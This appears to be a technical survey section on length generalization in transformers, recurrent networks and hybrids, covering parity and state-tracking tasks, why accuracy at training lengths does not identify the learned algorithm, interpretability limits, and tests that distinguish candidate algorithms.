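Hybrid networks combine recurrent layers with attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites evidence that even a small share of attention layers closes much of the gap in recall. The time each attention layer takes still grows with the square of the input's length, so interleaving the two kinds of layer reduces the total time spent on attention only by a constant factor, as *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026) points out.

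Attention can also undo the benefit of recurrence. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of length up to 25. One task was to recall the value paired with a given key, and another was to add all the values modulo 10. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained on each task separately.

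| Network | Recall, length 25 | Recall, length 100 | Sum, length 25 | Sum, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 80 | 98 | 10 |
| LSTM | 83 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM followed by attention | 100 | 89 | 100 | 10 |

On sums, the hybrid's accuracy fell to chance, although its LSTM could have solved the task alone and the attention layers only had to pass on the result. The researchers tried four other ways of combining the two parts, and all failed in the same way. At the training lengths, these hybrids were as accurate as the LSTM.

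To fix this, they first trained the hybrid with attention switched off, so that the LSTM had to learn the sum, and then trained both parts together. On sequences that required both the sum and a recalled value, hybrids trained this way stayed above 90% accuracy at three times the training length.

Hybrids can extrapolate without this procedure when the task is mainly recall. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), hybrids trained on lengths 20 to 50 did better on longer sequences than either a transformer or Mamba.

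Some problems need both abilities. Suppose a program stores a long list of bits, keeps five positions in the list as variables, swaps those variables many times and then looks up the bit at one of them. Merrill, Li and colleagues prove that a hybrid of attention and the extended Gated DeltaNet can solve this problem at every length. Recurrent networks alone can't, and neither can transformers unless TC0 equals NC1. In their experiments, the hybrid stayed accurate as the list and the number of swaps grew, while the transformer and the recurrent network got worse.

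They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. It matched a comparable transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. That result doesn't test state tracking directly. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, two other large hybrids, use Gated DeltaNet layers without the negative eigenvalues that let a layer flip a sign.

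## What does accuracy at training lengths show about the learned algorithm?

On sums of the training length, an LSTM and a hybrid of an LSTM with attention were both perfect, but at four times that length the hybrid could only guess. The general argument behind the example runs as follows:

1. A test set shows how a network behaves only on inputs like those it contains.
2. Several algorithms can agree on those inputs and disagree on others.
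3. Training often produces an algorithm that goes wrong on the others.
4. High accuracy on the test set therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network has learned.

The mere possibility of disagreement is enough for the conclusion. How often training goes wrong determines how much the conclusion matters in practice.

### What a random test set misses

Suppose a network computes the parity of a 100-bit string correctly whenever the string has fewer than 70 ones, and incorrectly otherwise. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, about 4 strings in 100,000 have 70 or more ones, so the network's true accuracy is 99.996%. A test set of 10,000 random strings would contain an average of 0.4 strings that the network gets wrong, so it would score 100% on about two test sets in three. If the probability of a one rose to 0.7, about 55% of strings would have 70 or more ones, and the network's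 accuracy would fall to about 45%.

Random test sets must be very large to include strings with many ones. A set needs about 76,000 strings to have a 95% chance of including one with 70 or more ones, and more than 5 billion to have the same chance of including one with 80 or more. Choosing strings by their number of ones takes far fewer, since 100 strings for each count from 1 to 99 make a test set of 9,900.

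There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, too many to check. Liu and colleagues point out that testing only inputs and outputs therefore can't establish whether their best networks are exactly right at that length. Even a test of every 100-bit string wouldn't show whether the networks are right on longer strings.

### Different algorithms with the same answers

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave an example of this problem. An operation called "quus" agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a child has only ever added numbers below 57, we can't tell from the child's answers which operation the child has learned.

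In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) consider a learner whose answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count. They prove that for any training length, there is a second learner that gives the same answers on every training input but a different answer on some longer one. The proof constructs the second learner by changing the first one's answers at values that never occurred in training.

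The theorem also shows that if a learner's actions depend only on finitely many situations, such as the current symbol combined with one of a fixed number of states, then being correct up to some finite length guarantees that it is correct on every input its memory can hold. For example, two n-state automata that agree on all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols agree on every string. If researchers knew that a network worked as a two-state automaton, they could prove that it computed parity by checking its answers on strings of up to two bits. They have no such guarantee about a trained transformer, whose attention can average over the whole input.

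Trained transformers learn different algorithms for the same task. Li and colleagues found two mechanisms for composing permutations, both accurate up to about the training length, and the order of the training data alone can determine which one a model learns. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they had not.

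The models were easier to tell apart by how their accuracy developed during training than by their final accuracy. Models that ended up with the parity-associative mechanism first learned whether the number of swaps was even or odd, across the full length of the training sequences, and only then learned the complete arrangement. The other models improved at both together.

### How often training goes wrong

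He and Wu trained three kinds of network on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, using strings of up to 40 symbols. They counted a run as fitting the task if it was at least 99% accurate on new strings of 31 to 40 symbols, and as extrapolating if its accuracy averaged at least 99% on strings of 41 to 500 symbols.

| Network | Runs that fit | Of those, runs that extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19 | 0 |
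| LSTM | 19 | 12 |
| He and Wu's own design | 30 | 27 |

The same score at the training lengths was therefore a good sign for one design but uninformative for the transformers. He and Wu's design had an advantage because they built its memory by hand to suit such tasks and trained only the part that controls that memory. All 12 of the LSTM's successes were on tasks that a finite automaton can solve.

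Accuracy is more informative when combined with knowledge from other sources about the network and the task. For a transformer, for example, it helps to know whether the task has a C-RASP program.

Even He and Wu's design learned something like quus when its training strings were too short. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, it agreed with addition on those sums but made errors on longer ones, more often in the higher bits. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols eliminated almost all the errors.

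### Looking inside at familiar lengths

Examining the network's internal computation might identify the algorithm when accuracy can't. But researchers usually do this with inputs like the training data, so their explanations can also fail on longer inputs.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested the common method of replacing part of a network with a simpler version and studying that version. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep, and reduced the vectors that control attention in the second layer to their strongest few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often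 disagreed with it, so an explanation based on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

By contrast, another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token, did slightly better than the original on strings with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate. On other strings, it matched the original closely.

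Transformers trained on Java code showed a similar gap. Simplifying one attention head that seemed to copy earlier words left 75% of the network's predictions of repeated words unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on other programming languages. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest dimensions can capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but miss finer details that matter on unfamiliar inputs.

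In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two kinds of bracket nested up to four deep. All the networks were at least 97% accurate on similar strings. But on one test string, networks that differed only in their random starting weights had attention patterns almost as different from one another as random patterns would be (an average distance of about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random patterns).

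A two-layer transformer can provably handle bracket sequences of any length while attending equally to every token. A network can therefore have a sound algorithm without the attention pattern a researcher might look for, in which each closing bracket attends to its matching opening bracket.

The trained networks were far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it should no longer affect the prediction, so the contributions of its two brackets should cancel. No single attention pattern reveals how completely they cancel, but networks with more complete cancellation did better on long strings, and training that encouraged cancellation improved length generalization.

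Later work has not settled the question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) asks what follows if an internal variable exists only on the narrow set of inputs that researchers used to find it. It warns that this becomes more likely as search tools grow powerful enough to overfit, but also suggests that finding a concrete algorithm in a network may justify some confidence about new inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) is more optimistic, as its title indicates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) questions whether a network's behaviour has only one valid mechanistic explanation.

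Experiments on automata suggest that a probe or an intervention can correctly identify a model's mechanism without showing how long an input the mechanism can handle. In Li and colleagues' experiments, probing and activation patching always agreed on which of the two mechanisms a model used. The mechanism gave some indication of how well the model would generalize, but only running the model on longer inputs showed where it failed. Similarly, transformers that wrote out their states had a clear internal lookup from state and symbol to next state but still failed on sequences only a few symbols longer than those in training.

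### Does length generalization identify the algorithm?

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* makes the converse claim that if a model can length-generalize, it has learned the correct algorithm rather than a spurious one. The paper defines perfect length generalization as solving inputs of any length. A network that met this definition would answer every input correctly, so in that sense the claim is true.

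However, no experiment can test every length. The LSTM that He and Wu trained on S5, for example, lost accuracy so slowly that it still got 85.8% of strings entirely right at 1,000 symbols, so a test only slightly beyond the training length could easily miss the decline. Even a network that is right at every length might not compute the states one after another, because the tree method is also correct at every length if the network has enough layers.

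Liang and colleagues looked for networks that give the right answers on longer inputs without going through the expected states. In one task, the state is a number from 0 to M − 1, and each input symbol x changes it by the rule

new state = (old state × x + 1) mod M.

They trained looped transformers on up to 11 such steps, supervising only the final state, and tested whether they generalized to longer inputs.

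| Modulus M | 11 | 19 | 29 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | prime | prime | prime | composite | composite | composite | composite | composite |
| One loop per input token, with input injection | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loop count independent of length, no input injection | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Composite moduli can be easier because some steps merge different states. With M = 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 takes both 3 and 8 to 31. Only five results are possible after this step, so most of the information about the old state no longer matters. If the next multiplier is 5, the rest disappears as well:

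5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6, which leaves 6 for every s.

A network can ignore everything before these two steps and still give the right answer. If each multiplier is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 49, later multipliers take about ten steps on average to erase an earlier state completely. In about a third of cases they take more than 11, so looking only at the last 11 steps would not always be enough.

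With a prime modulus and nonzero multipliers, two different states always lead to different next states, so every early state affects the final answer, however long the input. Parity and permutation composition have the same property.

Merging also helps explain what Liang and colleagues found inside the networks. As on the knowledge-graph task, they used each network's output layer to read a state after every loop. With M = 11, on inputs slightly longer than in training, the network that generalized gave the right state 95% to 98% of the time in nearly every loop. With M = 50, the network also generalized, but the expected states were hard to recover until the last few steps. They were also hard to recover until late for some randomly generated automata whose symbols merge states.

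Merging makes a task easier only in some respects. The second kind of network failed with M = 50, and the first kind succeeded with M = 11, where merging is impossible. M = 11 was also the smallest modulus tested, which may have made the task easier to learn.

A network may still hold a state that its output layer can't read. The output layer can recover a state only from a vector that already has the form of an answer, and the network could hold the same information in another form or spread it over several positions. Two networks trained to follow relations between entities illustrate the problem. After 15 loops on inputs with 14 relations, the output layer gave the correct earlier entities an average probability of 0.909 in one network and 0.067 in the other, yet the second network's final answers were more accurate (95.3% compared with 82.8%). The earlier entities had been readable in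 both networks at some point, but they didn't have to stay readable for the second network to answer accurately.

A behavioural test could help settle whether the M = 50 network relies on merging. The twenty multipliers not divisible by 2 or 5 never merge states. On long inputs made only of these multipliers, ignoring the early states would give wrong answers, so a network that relied on merging should fail.

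### Is a shortcut with a limited range wrong?

Someone could object that a shortcut which is exact up to 100 symbols is a correct algorithm for strings of that length. Liu and colleagues call shortcuts "perfectly valid" ways to represent a recurrent computation. Ordinary computers have limits too. A counter with a fixed number of digits eventually overflows, but we still say it can count.

This is right about shortcuts as defined, which are exact on every string of their length, but a trained network may not be exact. A network that scores 99% or even 100% on random strings can still fail on rare ones, as the example with 70 ones shows. Those errors may be too rare to matter if all future inputs come from the same source as the test set. The range of inputs a trained network handles correctly may also depend on a less obvious property than length, such as the number of ones.

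A limited range causes less trouble when its limits are known. The memory in He and Wu's design works like a set of dials that return to their starting position after L steps. Their theory predicts that, on random bits, a network trained to reverse strings will have an accuracy of

(L + ½(n − L)) / n

on strings of n symbols, once n is greater than L. With L = 60, for example, this gives 75% at 120 symbols. The measured accuracy was within 0.27 percentage points of the prediction on average. On the 2,562 test inputs within range, across eight tasks, the networks gave exactly the same output as they would have with unlimited memory. Nothing comparable is known for a transformer that has learned parity from examples, so its user can't tell in advance which strings are safe.

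### Tests that tell the algorithms apart

Doubling the length of random strings is the most common test, but it changes the length and the counts together. The table shows what three idealized algorithms should do after training on strings of 100 fair bits. The tree has seven layers, so it combines at most 128 symbols.

| Test strings | Counting with a learned table of remainders | Seven-layer tree | Symbol-by-symbol update |
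|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits with 80 ones | Unreliable | Correct | Correct |
| 200 bits with 50 ones | Correct only if attention still recovers the count | Unreliable | Correct |
| 200 fair bits | Unreliable | Unreliable | Correct |

Changing the number of ones while keeping the length fixed distinguishes counting from the tree, which random strings of 200 bits can't do. If the network outputs the parity after every bit, the arrangement of the ones also matters. A string of 50 ones followed by 50 zeros has a familiar total, but its count reaches 50 at the fiftieth bit, where 25 would be typical. For permutations, changing how often each symbol appears provides a similar test, since it can change the number of swaps without adding new transitions.

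Each of these tests applies to a single trained network. Anil and colleagues found that networks with nearly the same training loss can extrapolate very differently, so a claim about an architecture needs several training runs and the full spread of their results. The best run shows only what the architecture can learn. Data efficiency may give an early indication of extrapolation, since measuring the sharing factor in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* requires no long test strings, but so far the evidence for this link is a correlation.

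Interventions are most informative when researchers also run them beyond the training range. When Liang and colleagues swapped in another example's entity at the fourteenth relation, three beyond the longest training input, the looped transformer still applied the correct relation to it 95.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the learned step still worked there, but little evidence that it would work at the twenty-fifth relation. The same network failed on almost all inputs with 29 relations.

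He and Wu devised a test that needs only inputs of training length. They gave some of their networks the current step number as an extra input, and later shifted it so that a short string carried the step numbers of a long one. On reversal, duplication and a stack task, the shift changed at most 0.05% of the answers, and these networks made no errors at 500 symbols. On modular arithmetic, it changed between 33% and 55% of the answers, and accuracy at 500 symbols fell to between 29% and 67%. The test is easy to run on these networks because the step number is a separate input. In a transformer that has learned to count, researchers would have to find the count among the internal vectors before they could shift it.
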